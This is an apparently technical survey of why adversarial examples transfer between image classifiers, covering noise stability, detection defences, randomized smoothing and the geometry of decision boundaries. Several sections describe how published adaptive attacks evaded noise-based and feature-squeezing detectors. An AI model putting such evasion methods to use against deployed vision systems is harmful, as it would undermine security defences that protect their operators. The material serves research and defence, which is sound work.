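On ImageNet, with noise of the same length as the perturbation, nearly every image either kept its label in all 100 noisy copies or lost it in all 100, which the averages don't show. A flat boundary cannot make an adversarial image lose its wrong label in every copy, since each copy would have at least an even chance of keeping it. A curved boundary can, because the curvature shifts every copy by nearly the same amount. Premise 2 therefore seems to hold consistently for some ImageNet examples and fail completely for others.

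The digit classifiers gave smoother results. Light noise returned more adversarial images to the correct label on the linear classifier than on the convolutional network, but under strong noise more of the linear classifier's images stayed adversarial. The formula $\Phi(m/\sigma)$ predicts a similar pattern for flat boundaries. If the depth $m$ is small, the share of images that stay adversarial drops quickly as the noise $\sigma$ grows, then levels off above zero.

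Tabacof and Valle also tried noise drawn from the distribution of the perturbation's pixel values, a distribution with more extreme values than a bell curve. This noise changed more labels on ImageNet than Gaussian noise of the same variance, but the difference was small on MNIST. Neither kind of noise had the spatial pattern of a real perturbation. A displacement may well have a spatial pattern, so an adversarial example that withstands the noise may not withstand a displacement of the same length.

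### Using noise to detect attacks

If adversarial examples are less stable than ordinary images, adding noise should reveal them. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) built a detector on this idea in *The Odds are Odd*. It adds noise to an input many times and measures how the predicted class's score changes relative to every other class. It flags the input if the average shift towards some other class is larger than normal for clean images.

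*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector that flags an input if noise changes the predicted probabilities too much, or if an attack needs too many gradient steps to change the label. The second condition catches examples that an attacker has pushed far beyond the boundary to make them withstand noise.

The table shows the share of adversarial images that each detector flagged, first for attacks designed without considering the detector and then for attacks designed to evade it. The figures in brackets are the shares of clean images flagged by mistake.

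| Detector | Images and network | Attack ignores the detector | Attack designed to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score shift under noise (Roth and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 99.1% (0.2%) | 0%, in the test by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues |
| The same method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 96.6% (1%) | 0.3% (1%), in the test by Hosseini and colleagues |
| Noise and gradient steps (Yu and colleagues) | ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 97.6% (5%) | 0%, in the test by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues |

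The first column of results looks like strong evidence against premise 2, at least for examples from standard attacks. Roth and colleagues also found that closeness to the boundary did not explain why the examples failed under noise. On CIFAR-10, the straight line from an original image to its adversarial example crossed the boundary 43% of the way along on average, so more than half of the perturbation lay beyond it. The nearest boundary in any direction was 0.37 away from adversarial examples and 0.27 away from the originals. If the boundaries were flat, the adversarial examples would be more stable than the originals, but noise shifted their scores back towards the correct class. Roth and colleagues describe the adversarial region as a cone surrounded by the correct class, which resembles the case where the boundary bends around the example.

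However, noise can shift the scores without changing the label. In the same experiments, noise made the correct class more probable but, on average, never made it the most probable. A detector can therefore flag nearly every adversarial example even if many of them keep a wrong label under noise. When the label does change, it may change to another wrong class, and the example would still count as a success for an untargeted attack.

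*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) explains why this detector catches such different kinds of example. Its statistic is the sum of two quantities: how strongly the noisy copies favour another class, and how confident the network was before the noise. Shortest-perturbation examples lie close to the boundary, so noise often changes their label and the first quantity is large. Attacks that keep raising the loss within a fixed limit on perturbation size make the second quantity large, because they drive the network's confidence abnormally high. Detecting an example from these attacks therefore gives little evidence about whether its label would survive noise.

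To evade the detector, Tramèr and colleagues picked a clean image from another class and searched for an adversarial example whose class scores matched those of that image. This cut detection to 17%. When they also averaged the attack's objective over noisy copies, detection fell to zero and the attack still fooled the classifier every time. Roth and colleagues had tried this averaging with the ordinary attack objective, and the detector still caught 71.4% of the examples.

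Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, reached the same result with a similar attack, which again changed no pixel by more than 8 of 255 levels. They made adversarial examples whose scores, with and without noise, matched the average scores of clean images in the wrong class. The noise was about 1.6 times as long as the longest perturbation they allowed, close to the $\sqrt2$ that two perpendicular perturbations would give. Over a range of noise strengths, the correct class became the most probable on average for standard examples, but it never did for the matched examples, which Hosseini and colleagues describe as "nearly as robust to noise as benign samples".

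Yu and colleagues show that adversarial images can withstand noise better when they lie further past the decision boundary. When their attack on ImageNet did not account for the noise test, that test alone separated adversarial from clean images perfectly. When the attack also minimised the effect of noise, the two groups began to overlap after about 100 steps. In one setting, a threshold that wrongly flagged 20% of clean images flagged only 6.6% of adversarial ones, so the adversarial images were typically more stable than the clean ones. They had also moved further from the boundary, and the gradient-step test detected 72.4% of them. This attack could change pixel values by up to a tenth of their range, often visibly distorting the picture.

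Yu and colleagues hoped that an attacker could not make an example both stable under noise and close to a boundary. On ImageNet, their detector still caught at least 49% of the examples made by their own combined attacks, again while flagging 20% of clean images. Tramèr and colleagues then made a very confident adversarial example and moved it back along the straight line towards the original until it passed both tests. Clean images already combine the two properties, as the $\sqrt d$ law predicts, so the geometry does not rule out an adversarial image that does the same. However, the evidence for closeness is weaker than it looks, because the detector counted gradient steps whose size varied enormously with the network's confidence, which made the count a poor measure of distance.

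Low stability is therefore a product of standard attacks, and an attacker can avoid it without a larger perturbation budget. Many adversarial examples satisfy premise 2 of the transfer argument, but most papers report transfer rates for examples from attacks that don't search for such examples.

### Printing, photographing and compressing

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, made adversarial images for an Inception v3 network, printed them on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone. Software then cropped and straightened each picture before the network classified it. The researchers deliberately left the lighting, distance and camera angle uncontrolled, so that variation in these could disrupt any perturbation that depended on exact pixel values. They did nothing to prepare the images for the camera, and the network still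 misclassified a large fraction of them.

Their measure, the destruction rate, is the share of images classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it that the network classifies correctly again once they have been photographed. An image that moves from one wrong label to another counts as a survivor. The measure therefore tests a weaker claim than premise 2, though that claim is sufficient for untargeted transfer. Photography can also make a network misclassify a clean picture, so some survivors may be misclassified partly because they were photographed.

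The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that examples from the one-step attack survived printing best in these experiments, while those from an iterative attack aimed at the least likely class survived worst. Wang and colleagues found a similar order in their transfer benchmark and explained it by overfitting, which may apply here too. Selection may also play a part, because the destruction rate leaves out images on which the attack failed from the start. If the one-step attack fails more often, its successes may come from images that were easy to push deep into a wrong class.

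Kurakin and colleagues also showed a few printed examples to a separate image-recognition phone app, which mislabeled a picture of a washing machine. This shows that an adversarial example can transfer through a camera, but they did not measure how often that happens.

Compression and similar processing remove more of the perturbation than random noise does. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested JPEG compression, coarser pixel values and two methods that rebuild the picture, either by smoothing it or by piecing it together from patches. The rebuilding methods worked especially well when the network had trained on images processed in the same way. The best defence stopped 60% of strong attacks when the attacker had partial knowledge of the system and 90% when the attacker had no access to it.

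A detector called Feature Squeezing works on the same principle and flags an image if smoothing or coarser pixel values change the network's prediction too much. In tests by Yu and colleagues, it caught 73.7% of adversarial images on ImageNet and 89.2% on CIFAR-10, while also flagging 10% of clean images. It caught about 2% or fewer when attacks were designed to evade it, so attackers can again avoid this fragility by preparing for it. Smoothing and coarser pixel values target the fine detail where perturbations tend to be, so an adversarial example that doesn't survive them could still withstand random noise.

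### What randomized smoothing proves

A theorem about noise and constant labels might seem to settle premise 2. It concerns randomized smoothing, which turns a classifier $f$ into another classifier $g$. To label an image, $g$ applies $f$ to many copies of it, each with random Gaussian noise added, and returns the most common label. If one label wins by a large enough margin at $x$, $g$ provably gives that label to every input within some distance $L$ of $x$.

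The reason is that the noisy copies of two nearby inputs form two overlapping clouds. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, bound the effect of the overlap. If the inputs are a distance $r$ apart, the probability of any label can differ between them by at most

$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{2\sigma}\right)-1.$$

Suppose there are two classes and $f$ gives label A to 99% of the noisy copies of $x$. A's share must fall by 49 percentage points before A loses its majority, and the bound rules that out for any input within $1.3\sigma$ of $x$.

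A finer comparison of the clouds gives a larger radius. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, used the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how much two distributions differ, with one measure for each $\alpha>1$. Between the two clouds it equals $\alpha r^2/(2\sigma^2)$, and applying $f$ cannot increase it. Li and colleagues calculated the smallest divergence that could change the most common label when the top two labels have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. The label of $g$ is therefore constant up to the distance $L$ given by

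$$L^2=\sup_{\alpha>1}\;-\frac{2\sigma^2}{\alpha}\ln\!\left(1-p_1-p_2+2\left(\tfrac12\big(p_1^{1-\alpha}+p_2^{1-\alpha}\big)\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\right).$$

For $p_1=0.99$ and $p_2=0.01$, this comes to about $1.9\sigma$. No guarantee based on these probabilities alone could exceed $2.33\sigma$, because a classifier with a flat boundary at that distance also keeps the same label for 99% of noise samples.

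In practice, one must estimate $p_1$ and $p_2$ from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty. More noise gives a larger radius for the same probabilities, but it makes $f$ less accurate and narrows the gap between $p_1$ and $p_2$. On CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues report networks with over 82% accuracy on clean images and a guaranteed accuracy of 45% against perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.5.

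The guarantee applies to $g$, not to the labels that $f$ gives to individual inputs. In the earlier example of a tiny disc of label B in a plane of label A, noise almost always moves the centre out of the disc, so $g$ gives label A there and at every other point. The theorem holds for $g$, but $f$ still has an adversarial example. Li and colleagues make the same distinction when they discuss training with noise. An earlier attempt to resist attacks by training alone had failed, and their method depends on adding noise at test time as well.

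Applied to $f$, the theorem also limits when premise 2 can hold. Suppose that 99% of an image's noisy copies keep its correct label, and that an adversarial example lies within $1.9\sigma$ of the image. Then the correct label is also the most common one among the adversarial example's noisy copies, and fewer than half of them keep the example's wrong label. Premise 2 therefore fails for the example at this noise strength, even though premise 1 holds for the image.

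For an image of 150,528 dimensions, this limit matters only if the noise is much longer than the perturbation. When the two are equally long, $1.9\sigma$ is about 0.5% of the perturbation's length, so the adversarial example lies far outside the guaranteed ball. The two premises conflict only when $\sigma$ is more than about half the perturbation's length, which makes the noise some 200 times as long as the perturbation. The displacement in premise 3 is far shorter, since two perturbations of equal length can differ by at most twice that length.

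## How close the decision boundaries of separately trained models lie

Premise 3 is about two networks, so adding noise to one network's inputs can't settle it. Whether the displacement is harmless depends on where the target's decision boundary lies. If the source's and target's boundaries are close together around an image, an example slightly past one is probably past the other.

Researchers cannot map a whole decision boundary in 150,528 dimensions, so they sample it. Some take a flat slice through the input space and colour each point by the label each network gives it. Others move an image along a straight line and record how far it goes before each network changes its label. The main measurements of both kinds date from 2016 and 2017 and used networks that were often much smaller than current ones.

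### Slices through the input space

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, compared five convolutional networks trained on ImageNet: three versions of ResNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. They took a photograph $x$ of an anemone fish and two perpendicular directions of length 1. The first direction, $u$, was VGG-16's gradient at the photograph, and the second, $v$, was random. They then gave each network the images

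$$x+a\,u+b\,v$$

for many values of $a$ and $b$, and coloured each point $(a,b)$ by the resulting label. On such a map the original photograph is at the origin, and the lines between colours are cross-sections of the network's decision boundaries.

Each of the five networks gave the correct label only in a central area, and the boundaries of these areas lay close together. All five areas were narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. Moving an image along this gradient, which was computed from VGG-16 alone, therefore also took it quickly out of the area where the other four networks were correct. Moving it far enough would fool all five.

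However, this picture covers only one plane for one photograph. Two decision boundaries can cross a plane along the same line and differ everywhere else. We also learn little from the random axis, because a step in a random direction hardly moves an image towards any particular boundary.

The maps also show a small hole inside VGG-16's correct area where the network gave a wrong label, which fits the older idea of adversarial "pockets". The other networks had no such hole, so an attack that stops inside it fools only VGG-16. Liu and colleagues suggest that holes like this may partly explain why very small perturbations rarely transfer.

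One experiment tested the effect of perturbation size on 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly. At a root-mean-square size of 1.2 to 1.6 pixel levels out of 255, every adversarial example fooled its source network, but the other networks still classified 84–100% of them correctly. At about 23 levels, the other networks classified only 5–39% correctly. Gaussian noise of nearly the same size left 67–86% correct, so the direction of the perturbation clearly mattered. But 23 levels is a large perturbation, since the benchmark by Wang and colleagues allowed no pixel value to change by more than 16.

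Moving an example further along a gradient doesn't always help it transfer. On a straight line along VGG-16's gradient, ResNet-152 soon mislabeled the image, then returned to the correct label, and switched several more times. Liu and colleagues count four separate stretches of wrong labels. An example can therefore be well past the target model's nearest boundary, and the target model can still label it correctly.

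The networks agreed much less when the attacker wanted a particular wrong label. Targeted examples made on one network always got the chosen label from that network, but got it from another network only 0–4% of the time. In the maps of the anemone fish, no network gave more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels in any one plane, which helps to explain why a single step along the gradient almost never reaches a chosen label, even on the source network.

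That can't be the full explanation for the longer searches, because they did reach the chosen label on the source. Liu and colleagues also made targeted examples that had to work on four networks together. The fifth network then gave the chosen label for 11–46% of the images, depending on which network was left out. In a second set of maps, which showed a plane containing one such perturbation, the areas with the chosen label had nearly the same centre on all five networks, but the area was much smaller on the network left out of the attack. So the target may well have a region with the chosen label in about the same place as the source does, but nothing in an attack on a single source makes it stop in the part that the two networks share.

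When untargeted examples made on VGG-16 also fooled another network, the two networks gave the same wrong label 17–23% of the time. That is more often than chance would produce with 999 possible wrong labels, but the argument from smoothness implies that they should agree most of the time.

### How gradients can disagree when boundaries do not

Liu and colleagues also computed the gradient alignment between the networks, which is the cosine of the angle between their gradients at the same image. The average over the images was between 0.01 and 0.04 for every pair of networks, so the gradients were almost perpendicular. This seems to contradict the maps, because an attacker uses the gradient to find the boundary.

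An example with two flat boundaries shows that there is no contradiction. Suppose an image sits at the origin and has four coordinates, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $e$. The source changes its label where

$$a+10b=1,$$

and the target changes its label where

$$a+10c=1.$$

Neither network uses $e$. On a slice that shows only $a$ and $e$, both boundaries are the same line, $a=1$. But the source's gradient points along $(1,10,0,0)$ and the target's along $(1,0,10,0)$, and the cosine of the angle between them is $1/101$, or about 0.01. Both networks depend weakly on $a$, and each depends strongly on a coordinate that the other ignores.

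An attacker who follows the source's gradient crosses the source's boundary after about 0.1 units and the target's after about 10. The real networks behaved in roughly this way. Tiny perturbations fooled only the source, but a single long step along its gradient, again about 23 levels in size, fooled the other networks 75–93% of the time.

A cosine of 0.01 to 0.04 is small, but larger than chance would produce. In 150,528 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.003 and is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its average over many images would be close to zero. The measured averages were all positive and several times larger than 0.003. Because a network's nearest errors are so close to the image, even a small shared component can be enough for a long step to cross the network's boundary.

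The gradients can also disagree because they describe only the immediate surroundings of the image. Suppose that one network's boundary is the line $a=1$ in a plane, and that the other network changes its label where the score

$$a-1+0.1\sin(1000\,b)$$

is zero. The second boundary ripples but never gets more than 0.1 away from the first. At the origin, however, the second network's gradient is $(1,100)$, which is almost perpendicular to the first network's gradient, $(1,0)$. A fast ripple can dominate the slope at a point while hardly moving the boundary.

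Real networks probably involve some of both. With a single flat boundary, an image moved *against* the gradient would never reach an error. On the maps, it reached one much sooner than an image moved in the random direction. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the gradient changing dramatically as the image moves away from its starting point.

Different gradients are therefore not enough to infer that two networks have different boundaries. Alam, Datta and colleagues (2022) make this inference in *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* to motivate a defence that combines an ordinary network with one trained on images with shuffled blocks. The defence may still reduce transfer, because different gradients lead attackers in different directions.

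### Distances along a line

A year after the maps, Tramèr and colleagues put numbers on the distance between boundaries. For a network $f$, an image $x$ and a direction $u$ of length 1, they defined the *minimum distance* as the distance the image can move along $u$ before its label changes:

$$D_u(f,x)=\min\{\varepsilon>0 : f(x+\varepsilon u)\neq f(x)\}.$$

The *inter-boundary distance* between two models is the difference between their minimum distances in the same direction:

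$$\big|D_u(f_1,x)-D_u(f_2,x)\big|.$$

The search for the decision boundary starts at an image and follows a line in one of three directions. The adversarial direction points to an adversarial example made from that image on the first model. The between-class direction points to the nearest test image with a different label. The random direction points to a random input that the first model puts in a different class. In each case, the search moves along the line in steps of 0.05 until the label changes.

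They did this for every pair of three kinds of model: logistic regression, which is linear; a support vector machine, which separates classes with the widest possible margin; and a small, fully connected neural network. The models either classified handwritten digits or sorted Android apps into malware and harmless programs.

As expected, the boundaries were closest to the image in adversarial directions, further away in between-class directions, and furthest in random ones. For most pairs of models and all three directions, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the first of them. For example, logistic regression's boundary was about 4 units from the image in the between-class direction, and the other models' boundaries were less than 1 unit from it. So the boundaries were similar even in directions unrelated to an attack, and between a linear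 model and a neural network.

For two neural networks, the average minimum distance to the source's boundary in the adversarial direction was 1.64, and the average inter-boundary distance was 0.32. On average, an example about 20% farther out than the source's boundary would also cross the target's, though the gap can be much larger for individual images. The measure records only the first change of label, so it would not detect a target's return to the correct label further along the line, as happened with ResNet-152.

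The support vector machine was an exception, with much larger gaps in adversarial directions when it was the source. Tramèr and colleagues think this is because their version learned to separate one digit at a time from all the others, which changes the problem the attack has to solve. Boundaries that are close in between-class directions are therefore not always close in the directions an attacker chooses.

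They also tested a target trained on adversarial examples, a common defence. The average gap between the boundaries in the adversarial direction nearly doubled, from 0.32 to 0.63. Adding this to the 1.64 needed to reach the source model's boundary gives 2.27, well within the attack's perturbation length of 5. They concluded that the defence had left the boundary roughly where it was and had mainly made the defended network's gradients less useful for attacking it directly. They tested an early form of adversarial training on small digit classifiers, so the result may not hold for later, stronger forms.

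A perturbation of length 5 is large for these images and can overshoot a decision boundary by a wide margin. Spread over 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, it is a root-mean-square change of 0.18 per pixel, about twice the relative size that Liu and colleagues used.

### How many directions transfer

If adversarial examples filled only a thin line leading away from the image, a small difference between two networks would be enough to prevent transfer. Tramèr and colleagues therefore counted how many perpendicular directions lead to an error. Suppose that the boundary is flat and at distance $r$, and that the attacker can use perturbations of length $\varepsilon$. A direction works if the cosine of its angle with the gradient is at least $r/\varepsilon$. The squared cosines of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so the number of working directions can't exceed

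$$\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{r}\right)^2,$$

and one can always choose directions that reach this limit, rounded down, as long as there are enough dimensions.

"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" reports that, for two fully connected digit networks and perturbations of length 5, an average of 44 perpendicular directions fooled the source network, and about 25 of these also fooled the target network. Random perturbations of the same length, drawn from the space that the directions span, fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. At least in this setting, the two networks therefore share a broad region of errors, and an example can move quite freely within it and still fool both.

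The figure of 25 is easy to over-interpret. Because the formula squares $\varepsilon/r$, doubling the length of the perturbation quadruples the number of directions on the source. For two convolutional networks, the averages were much lower, with 15 directions on the source, of which about 2 transferred. Random perturbations from the space spanned by these directions still fooled the target 63% of the time. Most research on photographs uses networks closer to the convolutional ones, so 2 is probably a better guide than 25.

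### Accurate models that share no adversarial examples

The boundaries of separately trained models might lie close together in experiments because any two accurate models must have similar boundaries. Tramèr and colleagues tested a version of this idea, the hypothesis that if two models are accurate on the same task and each is vulnerable to its own adversarial examples, those examples will transfer between them.

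For some data, a shift computed without using any model can fool several separately trained models. Researchers trained several models to tell the digits 3 and 7 apart, then computed the average 3 and the average 7. They moved each test image a fixed distance of 4 in the direction from its own digit's average towards the other's. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic model (which also uses products of pairs of pixels), from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. They also proved that accurate linear and quadratic models must both be vulnerable to this kind of shift if the data meet certain conditions, which the digits do.

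They then made the hypothesis fail by allowing negative pixel values and altering two pixels in the centre of every image. The two pixels had opposite signs in images of a 3 and the same sign in images of a 7. Their product therefore identifies the digit perfectly, but neither pixel alone separates the digits, and neither does a threshold on any weighted sum of the two. So a linear model has to classify by the digit's shape, whereas a quadratic model can multiply the two pixels and ignore the shape.

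Before this change, examples made with the one-step method transferred between the linear and quadratic models more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, both models were still easy to fool, but ordinary one-step examples fooled only the linear model, and changing the signs of the two central pixels fooled only the quadratic one. An attacker who wanted to fool both models had to combine the two perturbations.

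Both models are very smooth. A linear function has a constant gradient, and the gradient of a quadratic function changes at a constant rate. Each model can keep its labels under a little noise, both around ordinary images and around its own adversarial examples. Premises 1 and 2 could then hold for both models, but premise 3 would fail because the displacement would undo the only change that the target responds to. Smoothness is therefore not enough to produce transfer, and the two models also have to rely on some of the same features of the image.

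The task is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real dataset behaves like this. But it shows that the smoothness and accuracy of the models cannot explain transfer without considering what the models have learned from the data.

### Predicting a single example

*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, by Ziv Katzir and Yuval Elovici, defends the view that decision boundaries determine transfer. Other researchers had doubted this because targeted and untargeted examples transfer at different rates, and because the rate can change when the source and target models swap roles. Transfer should apparently work equally well in both directions if it came from similar boundaries.

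Katzir and Elovici reply by considering one adversarial example at a time. They argue that whether it transfers depends only on whether one of the target model's decision boundaries separates it from the original image. This follows from the definition of a decision boundary, so their proof restates what transfer is more than it explains why it happens.

Once the attacker has made an adversarial example, the source model can't affect whether it transfers. The source's architecture, gradients and smoothness matter only because they influence which example the attacker makes. This fact helps sort out other explanations, and it also answers the objection about swapping the source and target models. Swapping them produces different examples, in different directions and at different depths, and these can transfer at different rates even if the gap between the boundaries stays the same.

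Katzir and Elovici tested how much the decision boundary moves when networks differ only in their random starting weights. They trained 102 VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same data and procedure, and used two as sources and the other 100 as targets. For each of 100 test images, they made 100 adversarial examples on each source, using the same settings for both. They then checked whether matching examples from the two sources had the same result on the targets.

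Two matching examples had the same result on a target model 80% of the time for untargeted transfer and 82% for targeted transfer. But many examples fooled no target, and these count as agreement. Without them, the figures dropped to 27% and 14%. Two examples that transferred independently at equal rates would agree at least half the time if shared failures counted, so the lower figures presumably exclude most shared failures. If so, when at least one of two matching untargeted examples fooled a target, both did only about a quarter of the time.

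Katzir and Elovici conclude that an attacker can't predict whether a given example will fool a given target, even when the attacker knows the target's architecture and training data. Their choice of attack limits this conclusion, because the attack moves along the source's decision boundary and ends very close to it, so the examples barely cross it. Such an example fools the target only if the target's boundary is nearer to the image than the source's in that direction. The attack also tends to pick directions in which the source's boundary is unusually near, so the target's will more often be further away. In a similar experiment with one source, untargeted examples fooled 36% of the targets on average, which fits this account. The experiment shows that the boundaries of these networks don't coincide, but it is much weaker evidence about examples that go further past them.

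Transfer depended heavily on the image. In the same one-source experiment, the standard deviation of the share of targets that an example fooled was 0.45 over all examples, but averaged only 0.19 among examples made from the same image. Some photographs seem to lie near the boundaries of almost every copy of the network, and others near the boundaries of only a few.

The average success rate of transferred attacks is easier to predict than the result of a single attack. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, compared many convolutional networks by how similarly their internal layers respond to the same images. A simple statistical model used these similarities to predict the success rates of some transferred attacks with over 90% accuracy. The results varied between subsets of the data, so the predictions may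 not hold for other images.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

The older measurements leave out vision transformers, which now matter as much as convolutional networks do. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) mapped the decision regions of different architectures. Training the same architecture repeatedly gave strongly similar boundaries, while changing the architecture visibly changed them. This doesn't conflict with the results for the 102 copies of VGG-19, because two maps can look alike even if their boundaries are far enough apart to affect how an example right next to one of them is classified.

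Their maps show planes through three images, so they cover the space between real images rather than the direction of an attack. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, found this approach impractical for ImageNet, because its 1,000 classes allow more than 160 million combinations of three. They also tried the distance measure from Tramèr and colleagues on ImageNet networks, but the search often failed to converge.

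So they used transfer as the measure of closeness. They attacked each of two networks, changing each pixel value by at most 8 levels, and measured the percentage of each network's examples that fooled the other. Their score is the logarithm of this percentage. The average scores below are converted back into percentages.

| What differs between the two networks | Both are ResNet-50 | Both are ViT-S, a transformer |
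|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 69% | 67% |
| Settings such as the learning rate | 57% | 68% |
| Training method, such as the way of altering training images | 26% | 31% |

The corresponding average for 69 networks with different architectures was only 15%. The basic type of architecture, such as convolutional network or transformer, was the most important single factor.

If boundaries explain transfer, these figures suggest that the boundaries of two copies of a transformer are about as close as those of two copies of a ResNet, and that the boundaries of different types of network are much further apart. But the figures aren't evidence that boundaries explain transfer, because Hwang and colleagues infer the closeness of the boundaries from the transfer rate.

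*The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) compares networks' internal responses to images and finds that transformers closely resemble one another, convolutional networks resemble one another less closely, and the two groups have little similarity. Adversarial examples can still transfer well between the groups. In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), perturbations made against one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reproduced 82–91% of its errors on four other ResNets and 73–81% on four vision transformers. The other ResNets also gave the same wrong label as the source more often than the transformers did. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) finds that adversarial examples made against adversarially trained networks transfer better than those made against ordinary networks, both within each type of architecture and between the two.

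Together, these results are evidence against a simple link between how networks work internally and where they change their labels, though none of them measures the distance between boundaries. A ResNet and a transformer can represent an image quite differently and still make many of the same errors when it changes in a particular way. Perturbation size doesn't explain every failure to transfer either. On medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports that a 16-fold increase in the permitted size raised the success of transferred attacks on convolutional networks only from 75.5% to 79.0%. If a narrow gap between the boundaries were the only obstacle, the larger perturbations should have made far more of the remaining attacks succeed.

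## When an example made on one model crosses another model's boundary

Premise 3 treats the source's perturbation as an attack on the target plus a displacement that acts like noise. Testing it requires a definite rule for separating the two, and a flat boundary provides one. Suppose that the target's boundary is flat and lies at distance $r$ from the image $x$, and let $w$ again be the arrow of length 1 that points from $x$ straight at it. The source's perturbation $\delta_S$ has length $L$ and makes an angle $\theta$ with $w$. It splits into two perpendicular parts:

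$$\delta_S = (L\cos\theta)\,w + s,\qquad \|s\| = L\sin\theta.$$

The part along $w$ is an attack on the target, because it moves the image straight towards the target's boundary. The rest, $s$, is the displacement, which runs parallel to the boundary and brings the image neither nearer to it nor farther from it. If the target labels $x$ correctly, the example therefore transfers exactly when

$$L\cos\theta > r.$$

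This isn't circular, because the attack part can fall short of the boundary.

For an image the size of those in CIFAR-10, with $d=3{,}072$ and pixel values from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length $L=2$ changes a typical pixel value by about 9 of 255 levels. If the cosine is 0.1, the two directions are 84 degrees apart, which is nearly perpendicular. The perturbation still moves the image 0.2 towards the boundary. With $r=0.1$, that is enough for the example to transfer, even though the displacement makes up 99% of the perturbation's squared length.

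A random perturbation is much less likely to transfer. Its cosine with $w$ is typically about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.018, in size, so a random perturbation of length 2 moves the image only about 0.036 towards or away from the boundary. Transfer requires a cosine above $r/L=0.05$, which about 0.3% of random directions have. A cosine of 0.1 is small, but it is more than five times the typical size for a random direction.

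In this example, the displacement affects the target model much as noise would. The attack part alone would put the image 0.1 beyond the boundary. The actual displacement does not change that depth, and a random displacement of length 2 would preserve the wrong label about 99.7% of the time.

The result depends on the distance $r$. For a flat boundary, an error rate of 1% in noise with $\sigma=0.1$ implies a distance of 0.23. At that distance, the cosine would have to exceed 0.115, and the same example would fail to cross the boundary.

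### Comparing attacks of equal length

The split makes the displacement harmless by definition. Premise 3 looks less convincing if the target's own attack uses the same budget as the source's. That attack would be $2w$, and the displacement would be $\delta_S-2w$, which has length 2.68 and pushes the image 1.8 units back towards the target's boundary. Random noise of that length would typically move the image only 0.048 units in that direction, about 37 times less.

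The example still transfers because the target's own attack ends 1.9 units beyond the boundary, so losing 1.8 units leaves the example just across it. The argument's conclusion is therefore true here, but the displacement is nothing like noise. A more accurate version of premise 3 is that the source's perturbation combines a much weaker attack on the target with a large component parallel to the boundary.

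Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived an equivalent result from the loss function. They treated the target's loss as linear near the image and asked how much it rises when an attacker takes a step of length $L$ along the source's gradient. The answer is

$$\Delta\ell = L\,g\cos\theta,$$

where $g$ is the length of the target's gradient and $\cos\theta$ is now the gradient alignment between the two models. A direct attack on the target would raise the loss by $Lg$. The gradient alignment is therefore the share of the direct attack's effect that remains after transfer. At a cosine of 0.1, the transferred attack is a tenth as strong.

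In the flat condition, the distance $r$ equals the rise in loss needed for a wrong label divided by $g$. If two targets need the same rise, the one with the longer gradient has the nearer boundary, whichever source model the attacker uses. In a test on handwritten 8s and 9s, Demontis and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on large weights shortened a network's gradients and reduced its errors under attack.

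For attacks that use only the sign of the source's gradient, such as the one-step attack, gradient alignment is defined slightly differently. It is the sum of the sizes of the target's gradient over the pixel values where the two gradients have the same sign, minus the sum where the signs differ, divided by the total over all pixel values. If pixel values with matching signs contribute 55% of the total, the transferred attack has 10% of the direct attack's effect.

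The flat condition can also be used to estimate the effect of the nearly perpendicular gradients that Liu and colleagues measured. Their large perturbations were about 35 units long, so at a cosine of 0.01 to 0.04 they would move the image 0.35 to 1.4 units along the target's gradient. At the same cosines, their small perturbations would move it only 0.02 to 0.1 units.

### What curvature changes

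These calculations assume that the target's gradient stays constant as the input moves. Suppose instead that it can change by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. Consider the target's score for a wrong label minus its score for the correct one, so that the label changes when this difference becomes positive. At $x$, the gradient of the difference has length $g$ and points along $w$. Let $r$ be what the distance to the boundary would be if this gradient were constant.

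After the image has moved a distance $t$, the gradient can have changed by at most $\beta t$. The difference in scores is then still rising at a rate of at least $g\cos\theta-\beta t$. Adding this up from 0 to $L$ and dividing by $g$ shows that transfer is guaranteed if

$$L\cos\theta-\frac{\beta}{2g}L^2>r.$$

With the same $L=2$, $r=0.1$ and cosine of 0.1, a ratio $\beta/g$ of 0.02 gives guaranteed progress of 0.16, which is more than $r$, so the example must transfer. A ratio of 0.06 gives 0.08, which is less than $r$, so transfer is no longer guaranteed. The example may still transfer, because the inequality assumes the worst possible change in the gradient.

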